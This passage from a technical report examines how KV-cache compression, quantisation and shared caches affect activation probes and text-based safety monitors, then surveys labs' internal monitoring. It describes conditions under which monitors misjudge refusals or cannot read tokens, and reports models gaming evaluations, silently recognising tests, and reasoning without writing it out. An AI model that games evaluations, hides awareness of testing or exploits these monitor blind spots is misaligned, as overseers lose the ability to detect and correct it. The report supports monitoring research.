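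Some programs evict (delete) part of the cache to save memory. If a program keeps only the first four tokens and the latest 30% of a 2,000-token prompt, it deletes any revealing value at token 500, but a score the monitor already saved for that token is unaffected. The residual vectors at later tokens change because attention draws on fewer positions, so a threshold set with the full cache may no longer be right for either kind of probe.

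In September 2026, Chen, Zhou and colleagues showed in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* how such deletion can make safety monitors disagree. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of harmless filler, once with the full cache and once with the deletion rule just described. A monitor that looked for typical refusal phrases and a trained classifier then each judged whether the model had refused.

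| Qwen2.5-3B | Full cache | 30% of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to keywords | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals according to the classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy on maths questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

When the keyword monitor and the classifier disagreed, a human annotator sided with the classifier in 53 of 56 cases. The model was still refusing, but in different words, so an operator who relied on the keywords would have seen a safety failure that hadn't happened. The effect disappeared without filler, and also with SnapKV, a compression method that uses attention to decide what to keep. On another set of harmful prompts, the classifier also reported fewer refusals under compression (92.5% instead of 97.0%), so compression may sometimes change whether the model refuses. Both monitors read only the text. Probes may need new thresholds too, but Chen and colleagues did not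 test any probes.

**Quantisation.** Operators also store keys and values with fewer bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured refusals in eleven models and found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of them while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. This result again concerns behaviour rather than probe accuracy, but a rough calculation suggests when a value probe would suffer. Suppose each entry has a standard deviation of 1 and the program rounds it to evenly spaced levels between −4 and 4. The rounding error then has a standard deviation of about 0.15 with 4 bits and 0.77 with 2 bits. If true and false statements differ by 0.5 along the probe's direction, that difference is well above the error at 4 bits but below it at 2 bits. A probe on the current token's residual vector does not read the rounded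 numbers directly, but they affect that vector through attention.

Shared key-value heads and sliding windows are part of the model's design, so they limit a cache probe from the start. Shared heads leave fewer numbers to read, and sliding windows limit how far back the probe can look. In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to recent tokens, and a program can delete their older entries without changing the model's output. Once it does, a token outside the window has keys and values in only five layers (20,480 of 139,264 bytes), so a value probe trained on one of the other 29 layers can't read that token.

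**Reused caches.** Large services often share caches between machines to avoid processing the same prompt twice. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines three common ways of connecting vLLM, a widely used inference program, to a shared cache. All three look up entries by the text's tokens and a few basic facts about the model, but not by the version of its weights, their numerical precision, or any adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task). A machine can therefore load keys and values that a different version of the model computed from the same text.

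In Song and colleagues' tests, using a cache from the wrong adapter cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64. The harm from using the wrong weight version depended on the model and the task. They fixed the problem by adding the missing details to the cache lookup, which changed response times by at most 0.34 milliseconds. A value probe would face a similar problem, since a direction learned from one version's values need not mean the same thing in another's, but this too is an inference. A cache probe should come with the same details about the model it was trained on.

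Shared caches also create a problem for residual probes. When a machine loads a cached prompt, it doesn't compute the residual vectors for those tokens, so a running sum would miss the whole prompt. The operator can store the sum with the cached prompt, which takes 80 bytes in the example above, or run a fork, whose tokens attend to the loaded cache. Probing the stored values directly would also work, and this is probably the best case for doing so.

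### How far labs rely on internal monitors

AI companies already use probes, usually together with monitors that read text. The results from Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google runs in its public Gemini services. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system with activation probes in its first layer. The later layers are a model that reviews the text, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming its evaluation instead of doing the task.

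Anthropic also uses residual-stream vectors in audits before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a residual vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

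Such monitors are increasingly needed because written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words is now a focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that read activations directly.
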